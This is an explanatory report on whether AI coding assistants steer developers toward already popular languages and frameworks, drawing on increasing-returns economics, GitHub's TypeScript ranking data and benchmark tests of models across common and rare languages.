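# How AI coding assistants influence which languages, libraries and frameworks developers adopt

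## How an assistant's skill could change what people adopt

AI coding assistants include editors that complete a line of code, chat programs that answer questions, and coding agents, which edit a project's files, install packages, and run commands and tests by themselves. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, put the use of agents at 59% in its survey report *Agents on a leash* (2026), almost double the figure in its last annual survey. Assistants write better code with some technologies than with others, and they tend to favor certain ones. If developers follow these tendencies, technologies that are already popular may gain users simply because they are popular.

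Suppose a developer has to build a real-time chat server. She could write it in JavaScript, with the widely used pair Node.js and Socket.IO, or in Rust, with a package called Actix. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, included this task in their tests of assistants because the mainstream choice differs from the performance-oriented one. Suppose the server must hold a great many connections open on cheap hardware, so Rust suits the job better, but her assistant gets the JavaScript version working at the first attempt and needs several for the Rust one. She has a deadline, so she picks JavaScript, although she would have picked Rust if the assistant were equally good at both.

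JavaScript and Rust are programming languages, systems of rules for writing instructions to a computer. Node.js is the program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Socket.IO is a library, ready-made code that the developer's program calls to do a particular job, here keeping a connection open between browser and server. Actix is a framework, which provides the basic structure of a web application and calls the code she writes. Whichever she chooses becomes a dependency, outside code that her project needs to run. Each language or framework also has an ecosystem of libraries, documentation, users and maintainers, and she mostly chooses the ecosystem when she chooses the language. Switching a year later would mean rewriting the server.

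A language model learns about programming languages, libraries and frameworks from text, including public code, manuals, tutorials and forum answers. In training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a document, and its numerical weights are adjusted to make the right fragment more likely. The model will usually get a function's name, arguments and normal order of calls right if the function appears in a hundred thousand files, but it may invent a plausible function that does not exist if the real one appears in only twelve. The amount of public code varies widely between languages. Gu and colleagues list 185,000 Python projects with more than 100 stars (users' marks of approval) on the code-hosting site GitHub, against 1,200 for Erlang and 450 for Racket. A skill gap is the difference between how well a model writes code with one technology and how well it does with another.

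Training data also has a knowledge cutoff, and it contains little or nothing about tools released after that date, however good they are. Vale.Rocks' *AI is Stifling Tech Adoption* (February 2025) noted that Anthropic's latest models then had a cutoff of April 2024, and most of OpenAI's latest had one of late 2023. A framework released in the summer of 2024 was therefore missing from the training data of all these models. New versions of established libraries are also affected, but the essay considers this a smaller problem because enthusiasts will publish examples anyway. An assistant that can search the web or read a project's documentation partly overcomes the cutoff.

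### The four links of the loop

Together, these facts suggest a loop in which public code raises a model's skill, skill shapes choices, choices raise adoption, and adoption produces more public code for the next model to learn from. Gu and colleagues call the expected result a Matthew effect, in which the rich get richer. Each link in the loop needs its own evidence.

1. Public code raises model skill. The basic test gives one model the same tasks in several technologies and checks whether success rises with the amount of public code. Languages differ in difficulty too, so a correlation leaves room for doubt. A cleaner test would change the training data itself, or compare a library's old functions with ones that its maintainers added after the cutoff.

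2. Skill shapes choices. A developer may choose a technology because the assistant is good at it. The best evidence would come from an experiment that gives similar developers assistants of differing skill and records what they choose; what people say about their reasons is weaker. Or the developer names no technology at all, and the model makes a default pick. Researchers can measure this directly, by sending many requests that leave the choice open.

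3. Choices raise adoption. A pick has to last. The package should still be in the project months later, and the technology's share of new work should rise faster among people who use assistants than among comparable people who do not. A prototype that its author deletes the next day adds nothing.

4. Adoption produces more public code. The new users have to publish something (code, questions, tutorials), the material has to reach a later training set, and the later model has to improve more on this technology than on its rivals.

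The cycle stops if any link breaks. For instance, companies keep much of their code private. Vale.Rocks also suggests that AI companies try to keep machine-made filler out of their training data. Such filtering would weaken the fourth link at a time when assistants are writing more of what people publish.

GitHub's own staff stress the second link. Idan Gazit leads GitHub Next, the research group behind the assistant Copilot. In GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* (2025), he compares a model's skill in a language with a trillion training examples to its skill in one with thousands, and says of the gap, "That changes the incentive before you even start coding." In this account, developers before AI weighed where the program had to run, which libraries existed and what they already knew, and now they also consider how much the model can help.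 GitHub sells this help, so it has a commercial reason to overstate how much this matters, but the mechanism is plausible.

An assistant's default choice, however, need not reflect its skill. The Vale.Rocks essay tested four chat services by asking each one, three times, for a web app that could do anything. Claude and ChatGPT used the framework React and the styling tool Tailwind every time, Gemini always used plain web code, and DeepSeek varied. Training data may be part of the reason, but Anthropic's leaked instructions to Claude for the feature that displays such apps also named React and Tailwind. Twelve requests are far too few to measure the services' preferences, and the models are old, but the test does show that a company's product decision can look, from outside, like a bias the model learned from public code.

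The same loop works against a new tool. Models have few examples of it to learn from, so assistants help with it poorly. This puts users off, which leaves few examples for the next model as well.

### Adoption before AI

Developers concentrated on a few languages long before AI coding assistants existed. In *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013) collected descriptions of 213,471 open-source projects on the hosting site SourceForge from 2000 to 2010. Six languages accounted for 75% of the projects and twenty for 95%. They also followed developers from one project to the next. For a language picked at random, developers who had used it kept it for their next project 18% of the time and switched to one of the top six 52% of the time. Overall popularity and prior use alone predicted over 75% of choices.

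In a survey that Meyerovich and Rabkin ran in 2012, 1,679 people, nearly all of them professional programmers, rated fourteen possible influences on their choice of language for their latest project. Open-source libraries ranked first, with over 60% reporting a medium or strong influence. The rest of the top five were the need to extend existing code, the group's earlier use of the language, and the developer's and the team's familiarity with it. Simplicity came last, at 25%, and safety also ranked low. So a language's intrinsic features mattered less than existing libraries, code and experience. The respondents were readers of a few technology sites reporting on one past decision, but their answers fit the SourceForge record, which does not depend on memory.

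Languages that only one respondent had used still made up 6% of the projects in the survey. Less popular languages tended to be used in a few specialised fields, although even there the widely used languages usually had more users.

The theory behind this pattern comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Increasing returns means that each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter, for example because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from one another. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field by the economic historian Puffert, illustrates the model with small numbers. People arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Before either has any users, half of the people value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten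 adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1 for everyone.

At first people follow their tastes, and the gap between A and B drifts with the random order in which they arrive. Eventually one technology gets more than 20 adoptions ahead. Its lead is then worth more than 2 points, which outweighs a preference for the other, so everyone after that chooses the leader. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, describes the gap as a random walk between two absorbing barriers. If adoption made a technology less attractive, say by driving up the price of something it needs, the barriers would push the walk back and the market would settle near an even split.

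Lock-in is the state beyond the barrier, in which a technology keeps its lead because it is already widely used, even if its merits are poor. In a second example, A starts at 10 for everybody and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The two would be worth the same after thirty adoptions each, and after ninety each B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first person picks A because it is worth more at the start, and everyone after does the same because each adoption of A adds to its lead. Arthur's 1983 list of real cases includes the programming language Fortran, which engineers adopted for sound reasons in the 1950s and their successors found hard to leave.

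Two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubted that the second case happens much. According to Puffert, they argued that people with foresight would avoid it, because the owner of B could sell below cost until it had enough users and recover the loss later. They also disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur had repeated a report that the rival Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the boldest claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert replies that early on nobody knows which technology will turn out better, so nobody knows which to subsidise. This seems right, at least for new technologies.

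Programming languages have sponsors who try to steer their adoption. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page quotes Eric Schmidt, a former chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." The keyboard dispute is also a reason not to assume that whatever lost was better.

From Arthur's model and the SourceForge data, we would expect a popular technology to become more popular even without AI assistants, so such growth alone doesn't show that AI caused it. The same caution applies to TypeScript's rise to first place on GitHub in 2025. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results, writing that separating what AI adds from older biases remains an open question.

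### A small model of a growing lead

Two technologies of equal merit share a market, and the leader has a share x of it. Let the next adopter pick the leader with probability

x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g)

where g expresses how strongly present popularity bears on the next choice. It is easiest to see in odds. At x = 0.60 the leader's users outnumber the other side's by 1.5 to 1, and the odds that the next adopter joins them are 1.5 to the power g. With g = 2 the odds are 2.25, a probability of 0.69, so newcomers favour the leader more than existing users do and the lead grows. With g = 1 the probability is 0.60 and nothing changes on average. With g = 0.5 it is 0.55, and the lead shrinks.

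Now let half of all users (or half of all projects) give way to new ones in each round. With g = 2, the half that stays has a leader's share of 0.60 and the new half has 0.69, which averages to 0.65. Repeating the step gives these shares:

| Round | g = 2 | g = 1 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
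| 4 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The sum of the squared shares, a common measure of concentration, starts at 0.52 in every column. After five rounds, it rises to 0.84 for g = 2, while for g = 0.5 it falls to 0.50, the minimum for two technologies. High concentration alone does not create a monoculture, in which so many systems share one component or method that they fail together, because programs in one language can use quite different libraries.

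Mathematicians have studied the same rule as a game of dropping balls into bins, where each ball is more likely to land in the fuller bin. Oliveira and Spencer, in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, use p instead of g and assume that balls never leave their bins. If g is above 1, one bin eventually holds all but a negligible fraction of the balls, while if g is below 1, the shares even out. At exactly 1, the final share is random, weighted by the starting numbers. Their main theorem is that, for any g above one half, the chance that the bin with fewer balls ever takes a lasting lead falls exponentially with the number of balls already in play. An upset that is quite possible among frameworks with a hundred users is therefore almost impossible among languages with millions, even at the same percentages.

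Equal merit is a strong assumption, and it does not hold for the chat server. Suppose the smaller technology suits newcomers better, and this divides the leader's odds by a number m. The leader still gains share as long as (x / (1 − x))^(g − 1) is larger than m. With g = 2, an advantage of m = 1.5 is just enough to hold a leader at 60%, but holding a leader at 90% takes m = 9. This is lock-in, because a better technology that arrives later faces a larger leader and needs a larger advantage.

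The formula does not include the causes of g. Before 2020, these already included libraries, colleagues' habits and existing code. The loop claim is that g is higher with assistants than it would be without them. A rising share is not enough to show this, because it could also result from a g that was always above 1 or from a real advantage in merit.

### What would raise or lower g

Default picks could raise g a great deal. If a model chose the leading framework in every open request, a framework with a 60% share among users would have a 100% share of the model's picks, and g would be enormous for everyone who leaves the choice to the model. The overall effect depends on how many people leave it to the model. Beginners are the most likely to, because they have no habits that favor another option, and GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* reports that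 80% of new developers on the site use Copilot within their first week. Agents also leave more choices to the model, since they install packages in the middle of a task, where a user may never notice that there was a choice. A wide skill gap raises g among people who choose for themselves.

This effect weakens as a model's skill levels off. Arthur noted in 1983 that two technologies can share a market if their returns level off as adoption grows, and model skill may well follow the same pattern. Once a model writes both JavaScript and Rust almost without error, another million JavaScript files will hardly improve its JavaScript, and the developer of the chat server can go back to choosing the language that suits the server. Tests of models on popular and less popular technologies give some evidence of how near that point is.

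Agents can also learn a new language from examples while they work. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked for a program in a language too new to be in any model's training data. The first attempt did not compile. He then gave the agent Claude Code a copy of the language's own project, and it searched the examples, found its mistakes and produced a working program. This was one small program, and the agent needed good examples. Still, a folder of examples is far easier to get for a new tool than ten years of public code.

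Familiarity accounted for two of the top five factors in Meyerovich and Rabkin's survey. It favours languages people already know, so it must have contributed to g for as long as people have written programs by hand. A developer's own familiarity with a language matters less when an assistant writes the code. GitHub found that the use of shell scripting (short command programs, often in a language called Bash) rose 206% in a year in AI-generated projects. Gazit's explanation is that hardly anyone enjoys writing Bash, but an agent will do it for them. Assistants therefore make the model's familiarity with a language a factor in adoption while reducing the influence of the developer's own. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and g could rise or fall.

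The programmer Armin Ronacher has changed his mind about whether agents will entrench existing languages. In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) grants that agents do dramatically better on languages in their training data, and says he first expected the mass of existing code to cement the old languages in place. By February 2026 he expected more new languages. In August, in *Fast and Hard Code*, Ronacher (2026) went further and said that language choice matters much less than it used to, because people can have a model write or rewrite a program in a language they do not know. He adds that they now choose a language much more for its marketing. In the terms of the model, g may fall without merit gaining any weight.

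## TypeScript's rise to first place on GitHub

TypeScript is GitHub's main evidence for its claim that AI assistants change what developers adopt. In August 2025, it passed Python and JavaScript to become the most used language on the site. *Octoverse* (2025), GitHub's annual report on activity there, attributes the rise to frameworks that start new projects in TypeScript and to AI-assisted development, which it says benefits from strict types.

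TypeScript is JavaScript with types added. A type specifies what kind of value a variable can hold or a function can accept, such as text or a number. Before the program runs, a type checker reports code that contradicts the types. The compiler then removes the types and leaves ordinary JavaScript, because that is what browsers run. Java and C# also check types before a program runs, which is called static typing. In JavaScript and Python, such errors normally appear only while the program is running, if at all.

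Suppose a donation page adds a fee of 5 to the amount a donor types into a form. The form returns the amount as text, "20", so JavaScript joins the two into "205" without reporting an error. If the function that adds the fee declares its amount as a number, the TypeScript checker reports the mismatch before anyone opens the page. It also reports an error when a model calls a library function that does not exist, provided the library comes with a list of its functions and their types. A coding agent can run the checker, read the message and fix the line before the user sees anything.

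Types may also help while the model is writing. Andrea Griffiths, a senior developer advocate at GitHub, gives the example that declaring a variable as text rules out every operation that does not work on text. She also warns that code can pass the type check and still do the wrong thing. For example, type checking would not catch a model subtracting a fee instead of adding it.

InfoQ's *GitHub Data Shows AI Tools Creating "Convenience Loops"* (2026) repeats an often-cited statistic, that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. The figure comes from a 2025 academic study, which InfoQ cites by way of *Visual Studio Magazine*. It is a share of only the errors that a compiler finds, and a compiler finds little besides type errors and syntax errors. If a model made 100 mistakes and 20 of them stopped the program from compiling, the type checker would have caught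 about 19 of the 100. The statistic therefore doesn't show that models write better programs in TypeScript than in JavaScript.

### The figures behind the ranking

GitHub ranks languages by the number of different people who commit code in each one during a month, where a commit is a saved change to a project. It gives the August 2025 growth of the five largest languages both as a number of people and as a percentage, from which the earlier totals follow:

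| Language | August 2024 | August 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.58 million | 2.64 million | 66.6% |
| Python | 1.74 million | 2.59 million | 48.8% |
| JavaScript | 1.72 million | 2.15 million | 24.8% |
| Java | 0.84 million | 1.02 million | 20.7% |
| C# | 0.62 million | 0.75 million | 22.2% |

TypeScript had 2.636 million contributors in August 2025, about 42,000 more than Python, a lead of 1.6%. Much of the movement took place within one family of languages. TypeScript and JavaScript together grew by 45%, slightly less than Python did. (This counts people who used both languages twice.)

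Python was ahead in August 2024, but TypeScript rose from third place to first over the following year. Popularity alone should have widened Python's lead, so TypeScript must have had some advantage that outweighed its smaller number of users. That advantage could be its types, framework defaults or something else. TypeScript did benefit from JavaScript's popularity, though. Most JavaScript code is also valid TypeScript, so a model that has learned JavaScript has also learned much of TypeScript.

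The trade site AI News describes the ranking as a sign that the languages in use are rapidly narrowing, mostly towards a single family. GitHub's figures give this little support. The sum of the squared shares of the five languages in the table, which would be 0.200 if the shares were equal, rose from 0.227 to 0.238. Nearly 80% of new repositories (project folders on the site) created in the year to August 2025 used one of six languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, C++ or C#. TypeScript repositories grew by 78% and JavaScript ones by only 15%, which made the six more equal in some respects and less equal in others. If GitHub's growth rates for January to August hold for the whole year, the sum of squared shares within the six did not change, at 0.233 in both years.

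Small languages could still be losing ground, since neither sum includes them. But six languages also accounted for 75% of the projects on SourceForge between 2000 and 2010, so 80% on GitHub doesn't indicate a new kind of concentration. It is also unclear which repositories the GitHub percentage covers. The six languages add up to 30.7 million repositories, while GitHub counts 121 million new ones in total, so the percentage is presumably based on public repositories in which GitHub could detect a language.

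### The convenience loop

Griffiths calls her explanation a "convenience loop". When a task goes smoothly, people remember it and choose the same technology next time, and enough of these preferences can shift an ecosystem. Assistants now strongly influence what goes smoothly. A newcomer who uses Copilot in the first week will learn what "easy" means from what Copilot handles well.

This loop depends on human memory. InfoQ adds that it also feeds back into the model through new training data, and quotes Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, who says that a model's ability in a language is proportional to how much of that language its training data contained. That factor alone would have favored JavaScript over TypeScript, since people have been publishing JavaScript for much longer.

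In his interview with GitHub, Idan Gazit bases his argument about incentives on both training data and types. He says explicit types let him quickly tell whether generated code is correct. According to the article itself, developers switch languages when something makes their work faster, simpler or less risky, and those who use AI tools are more likely to choose typed languages for new projects. It gives no figure for that comparison, which would be hard to interpret even with one, because people who use AI tools may build more websites, where TypeScript is common anyway.

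Griffiths's account is also hard to disprove. She says that developers are moving toward technologies that work best with their assistants, but also that assistants remove the penalty for using awkward languages, so people can choose by usefulness. The first effect would strengthen the loop and the second would weaken it, so growth in almost any language fits her account, including the growth in Bash. She also asks readers how far AI support influenced their last three technology decisions, and tells those who answer "not much" that it probably mattered more than they realized. On this reading, either answer would support her view, and she gives no survey results.

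GitHub credited AI with TypeScript's rise in 2025, and the title of its 2024 *Octoverse* report had credited AI with leading Python to the top. Both claims can be true because AI can affect languages in two ways. People who build AI systems mostly write Python, since it has the libraries for training models, and Python accounted for nearly half of the new AI repositories in 2025. That demand would exist even if assistants could not write code. The claim about TypeScript concerns assistants that write ordinary software. A correlation between the spread of AI and the growth of a language does not separate these two effects.

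GitHub sells Copilot, so it has reason to prefer this explanation to the alternative that framework maintainers changed a setting. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, also develops TypeScript, and Griffiths's article ends by recommending a dashboard that tracks Copilot use.

### Framework defaults and the older trend

Web developers usually start a project by running a framework's setup command, which creates a working skeleton. According to GitHub, nearly every major front-end framework, including Next.js and Astro, now creates that skeleton in TypeScript by default. Anyone who accepts the default and saves a change becomes a TypeScript contributor.

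A framework can spread its default language without AI assistants, although the two causes can work together. If a beginner asks an agent for a website and the agent runs a framework's setup command, AI has brought in someone who might not have programmed otherwise, but the framework's maintainers have chosen the language. Blade, the page-template language of the PHP framework Laravel, suggests how much a framework can increase a language's use. Its number of contributors grew by 67% in the same year, as fast as TypeScript's, and GitHub attributes that growth simply to Laravel's popularity.

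TypeScript was also rising long before 2025. GitHub describes TypeScript's first place as the end of a decade-long shift toward typed JavaScript. In Australia, TypeScript climbed from 11th to 4th among the most used languages over five years, while JavaScript stayed first, according to Technology Decisions' *More than 2m Australians now coding on GitHub*. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) tracked each language's share of the developers who sent code to public GitHub projects from early 2020 to early 2026. They found that the changes in these shares began before coding agents arrived, which they date to February 2025.

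This rules out agents as the start of the trend. They may have sped it up, but in August 2025 they were still doing only a small part of the visible work. Malo and colleagues counted 16.46 million public commits in September 2026 that credited an AI tool, 19.8 times as many as a year before. That implies about 0.8 million in September 2025, while GitHub recorded nearly 100 million commits in August 2025. Credit lines are optional, so the true number was higher, perhaps much higher. Chat programs and line completion were already common, however, and could have influenced people who made commits themselves. *State of JavaScript 2026* (Dobler, 2026) reports that AI-written code reached 29% in the 2025 edition of a survey of JavaScript developers.

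### New accounts

GitHub gained more than 36 million accounts in the year, bringing the total to just over 180 million, an increase of about a quarter. The number of JavaScript contributors grew at almost exactly this rate. At the same rate, TypeScript would have gained about 395,000 contributors, but it gained 1,054,000. If newcomers choose languages in the same proportions as existing users, the site's growth accounts for a little over a third of TypeScript's gain.

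New developers probably don't use the same mix of languages as experienced ones. They have no old projects to maintain, so they start with the languages that today's tools use by default, while a developer with ten years of JavaScript code has to keep some of it running. More newcomers would raise TypeScript's share even if no existing developer changed language. GitHub notes that sign-ups jumped when it released a free version of Copilot in December 2024, so AI may have contributed by bringing people in. This effect would occur even if Copilot were equally good at every language.

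GitHub has gained accounts faster since then. Its total rose by 13.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a quarterly average of 5.9 million in 2023 and 2024, according to Malo and colleagues, who caution that the totals include inactive accounts.

### Types against training data

Types do not seem to be the main attraction for people who work with assistants, because the other large typed languages have not also grown quickly. Java and C# have static types and a great deal of public code, yet their contributor numbers grew by only 21% and 22%, slightly less than the number of GitHub accounts did. Python, which does not require types, grew by 49%. New repositories followed the same pattern: their numbers grew by between 9% and 12% for C++, C# and Java, and by 53% for Python.

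GitHub cites two small languages in support of the argument about types. Luau, the scripting language of the game platform Roblox, grew by 194%, and the typesetting language Typst grew by 108%. Each still had only about 3,600 contributors at the end. Luau therefore gained about 2,400 people, and a popular game could account for that many. But the growth of both languages is evidence against a strict version of the training-data argument, since models have been trained on far less Luau or Typst than Java.

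Gazit's example of a language with little training data is Haskell, whose type system is stricter than TypeScript's. His argument about types implies that Haskell should suit assistants very well, but he expects the lack of data to matter more. The figures for Java and C# suggest that even types and plenty of data together are not enough to produce a rise like TypeScript's. Unlike those languages, TypeScript runs wherever JavaScript runs, including in every browser, works with JavaScript's libraries, and is the default in web frameworks. Types could still matter to a web developer choosing between JavaScript and TypeScript. That would explain a shift from JavaScript to TypeScript, which is most of what the ranking shows.

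Counts of new packages provide a separate check on whether assistants favor the most popular languages. Malo and colleagues counted the new packages each month on several registries, which are public stores of libraries for a single language. Between ChatGPT's release and February 2025, the number of new packages grew by 1% a year on Python's registry and 19% on Rust's. Afterwards it grew by 23% and 123%. Growth also sped up more in Ruby and PHP than in Python. We would expect the opposite order if agents were pushing everyone toward the most popular languages. The researchers note that spam and changes in registry rules may have contributed, and a new package may have no users. Still, agents seem to have made it easier to publish in less popular languages too.

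### Why other rankings disagree

GitHub's own figures give a different leader when they count projects instead of people, and other measures disagree again:

| Measure | What it counts | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub contributors, August 2025 | People who committed code in the language that month | TypeScript, 2.64 million |
| New GitHub repositories, year to August 2025 | Projects, by main language | JavaScript, 9.35 million (TypeScript 5.39 million) |
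| Stack Overflow survey, 2026 | Respondents who say they use the language | JavaScript, 62% |
| TIOBE index, November 2026 | Engineers, courses and vendors | Python |

A person who starts ten small JavaScript projects and abandons them adds ten repositories but at most one contributor to a month's count, while a TypeScript project with forty people adds one repository and up to forty contributors. JavaScript's lead in new repositories therefore fits its use in short scripts and exercises, and TypeScript may be more common in projects with several contributors.

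More than 30,000 people answered the survey reported in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). SQL (the standard language for querying databases), HTML/CSS and Python followed JavaScript, at 58% each. The top ten was mostly the same as the year before. Respondents can name several languages, and a language counts the same whether they use it occasionally or full time. TypeScript developers will often name JavaScript too, since they use its libraries and read its error messages. The survey also probably reaches few people who have just opened a GitHub account, because it runs on a site for programmers. Its rankings therefore change slowly, even if the languages used in new projects are changing fast.

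The TIOBE index is based on the numbers of skilled engineers, courses and vendors for each language, according to Slashdot's *Programming Language Popularity Increases for R, Julia, and Rust (but Not Go)* (2026). Because it does not measure code, it follows teaching and business more closely than current projects. *Indice TIOBE de novembre 2026* (2026) reports that Python kept first place in November 2026. The sources also differ on Rust, which rose to 12th in Stack Overflow's survey and dropped out of TIOBE's top ten the following month.

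*GitHub Language Trends*, an independent index of public activity on GitHub, changed its counting method in 2025, and the effect can look like a change in language use. Until September, the index assigned each project to its main language. GitHub then removed the language from its activity records, and since October the index has divided each project's activity among all its languages according to the amount of code in each. If a project that is 60% TypeScript, 30% CSS and 10% HTML receives 20 pull requests (proposed code changes), the old method counts all 20 as TypeScript. The new method counts 12 as TypeScript, 6 as CSS and 2 as HTML, so a chart spanning the change would show TypeScript falling in this project even though its developers were working as before.

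### Counting languages when agents write the code

Agents have become much more active since TypeScript took first place. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), published on October 28, reports that commits and pushes reached new highs as developers built with agents. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million such requests in September. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the true share is probably higher.

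This makes any language ranking harder to interpret. A ranking by commits or pull requests gives most weight to whoever runs the most agents. A ranking by contributors avoids that problem, but an agent's owner can count as a contributor in every language the agent commits under her name, even those she can't read. According to Rojas, 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of others, which gives them more opportunities to touch a second language. In August 2025 a TypeScript contributor had usually at least worked with the code, but a year later she may have asked an agent for a booking page without ever learning that it was written in TypeScript.

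Filters help only partly. *GitHub Language Trends* removes accounts with "bot" in their names, Copilot, and any account with more than 1,000 events in a month. An agent that uses its owner's account passes the first two filters, and the third may remove the owner's own activity along with the agent's.

### What would separate the causes

GitHub describes its findings about AI and developer activity as observational, and it invites outsiders to run experiments inside repositories, for instance by giving an agent to different projects at different times. Such an experiment could show whether agents speed up work, but it would provide little evidence about language choice, because a repository normally has a main language already. To test the convenience loop, researchers would have to assign assistants before people begin new projects.

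A natural experiment could do something similar if an assistant became available or unavailable in only some places. GitHub already publishes the number of developers using each language by country and quarter. Suppose one country blocked the leading assistants for six months. If assistants are driving the move to TypeScript, its share of developers there should grow more slowly than in similar countries, then catch up after the block ends. The block should make little difference if framework defaults are responsible, because the setup commands would work as before. The free version of Copilot is less useful for this purpose because it came out everywhere at once, leaving no country for comparison.

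A survey would be cheaper. It could repeat Meyerovich and Rabkin's 2012 question about what influenced developers' latest choice of language, with AI support, the framework's default, an employer's existing code and "I did not choose" as separate answers. The last answer is needed because a growing number of developers leave the decision to the model, and they can't report reasons for a decision they didn't make.

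## Tests of how well models use popular and less popular technologies

Researchers can test the first link in the loop, that more public code makes models more skilled with a technology, without tracking developers. Their results support this link for rare languages. Extra code makes much less difference among common languages, and the strongest coding agents can do well even in languages with hardly any public code.

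### Algorithm problems in nine languages

Gu and colleagues took 3,011 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise on algorithm problems, and asked five models to solve each one in nine languages. Each model had one attempt at each problem in each language, and the site's automatic judge accepted a program only if it passed every hidden test. The table shows the percentage of problems each of three models solved, with languages ordered by their number of GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

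| Language | Starred projects | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 185,000 | 79.8 | 67.9 | 42.0 |
| JavaScript | 172,000 | 75.7 | 64.5 | 45.6 |
| Java | 125,000 | 79.4 | 68.6 | 45.5 |
| C++ | 85,000 | 78.8 | 68.6 | 41.7 |
| Go | 45,000 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 39.2 |
| C | 42,000 | 67.8 | 58.6 | 38.4 |
| Rust | 38,000 | 71.2 | 51.8 | 24.0 |
| Erlang | 1,200 | 24.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
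| Racket | 450 | 20.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

DeepSeek-V3, the best of the five models, solved between 68% and 80% of the problems in seven languages, but less than 25% in Erlang and Racket. Among the seven, popularity matters little. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 9 points higher in Python than in Rust, although Python has almost five times as many starred projects. It also scored higher in Go and Rust than in C, although Gu and colleagues count C as popular and the other two as less popular. Performance must drop sharply somewhere between 38,000 and 1,200 starred projects, but the study tested no languages in that range.

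The paper reports that DeepSeek-V3 scores an average of 44.8 percentage points higher on popular languages than on less popular ones. But in a plain average of the scores in the table, the five popular languages get 76.3% and the other four get 48.3%, a gap of 28.0 points. The published gap is larger than the plain one for the other four models too, by 6 to 9 points. Neither average describes the results well, because Go and Rust are counted as less popular but score like popular languages. Without them, the gap is 54 points.

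Some of the Python score may reflect memorized solutions, which are of little use to a developer with a new problem. People have published solutions to many LeetCode problems, probably far more in Python than in Racket. Gu and colleagues say they chose problems released in 2025 to reduce such recall, but they list DeepSeek-V3's knowledge cutoff as March 2025, so the model could still have seen solutions to some of them.

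### Why so many programs failed to compile

Compile errors, in which the compiler rejects a program before it runs, made up 95% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures in Erlang and 88% in Racket. This is probably because a model trained on few examples of a language uses syntax from languages that were more common in its training data. Erlang, for example, has no while loop, and its functions must end in a full stop. A single while loop, or a semicolon at the end of a function, makes a solution fail even if its algorithm is right.

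Small mistakes of this kind can turn a moderate difference in fluency into a large difference in scores when the model has only one attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a mistake that causes the program to fail in 1% of the lines it writes in Python and 5% of those it writes in Erlang. A 15-line program would then have no such mistakes 86% of the time in Python and 46% in Erlang. For a 50-line program, the figures would be 61% and 8%. DeepSeek-V3's actual scores have a similar pattern. It solved 89% of the easy problems in Python and 49% in Erlang, but 59% and 5% of the hard ones.

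The test set-up probably made the Erlang results worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Turbo solved none of the 3,011 Erlang problems, of which 765 were easy. Four of the five models did better in Racket than in Erlang, although Erlang has more starred projects. One possible cause is that LeetCode's judge calls a function by an exact name, and a model that has to guess the name from the problem's title will sometimes get it wrong.

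Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures in the popular languages fit this explanation. Its compile and runtime errors together came to 726 in Python, 757 in C++, 778 in Java and 781 in JavaScript. These totals would be unlikely to be so similar if syntax were the main problem, because the four languages have very different syntax. Compile errors made up most of the model's failures in C++, Java, C, Go and Rust. According to the paper, compile errors dominate in rare languages, while most failures in popular ones are wrong answers or runtime errors. But its own results show that difference only for Python and JavaScript, which have no separate compile step in these tests.

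In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) later tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on problems from the practice site Exercism, giving it the starter code for each one. GPT-5 solved 35 of 47 problems in Erlang and 45 of 50 in Python, a gap of about 16 percentage points. These results aren't directly comparable with the LeetCode results, because GPT-5 is a stronger model than any of the five tested there and Exercism's problems may be easier.

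### Web applications in six stacks

Gu and colleagues also tested whole applications. They wrote requirements for 17 small programs, such as a cinema booking system and a record of car-park payments, and had AI tools build each one in six stacks. A stack is a set of frameworks and libraries that together run a web application, usually one for the pages, one for the server and one for the database. The tools were Cursor and CodeBuddy, both running Claude Sonnet 4, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5. The experimenter wrote no code and only pasted error messages back into the chat until the application worked or the tool reached the limit on attempts.

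Applications built with three stacks (Vue with Spring Boot, React with Express, and Django) often worked within three attempts. Those built with Svelte and FastAPI or with SolidJS and Actix failed far more often, and many needed more than five attempts or never worked. Building applications is closer to how people use assistants than solving LeetCode problems is.

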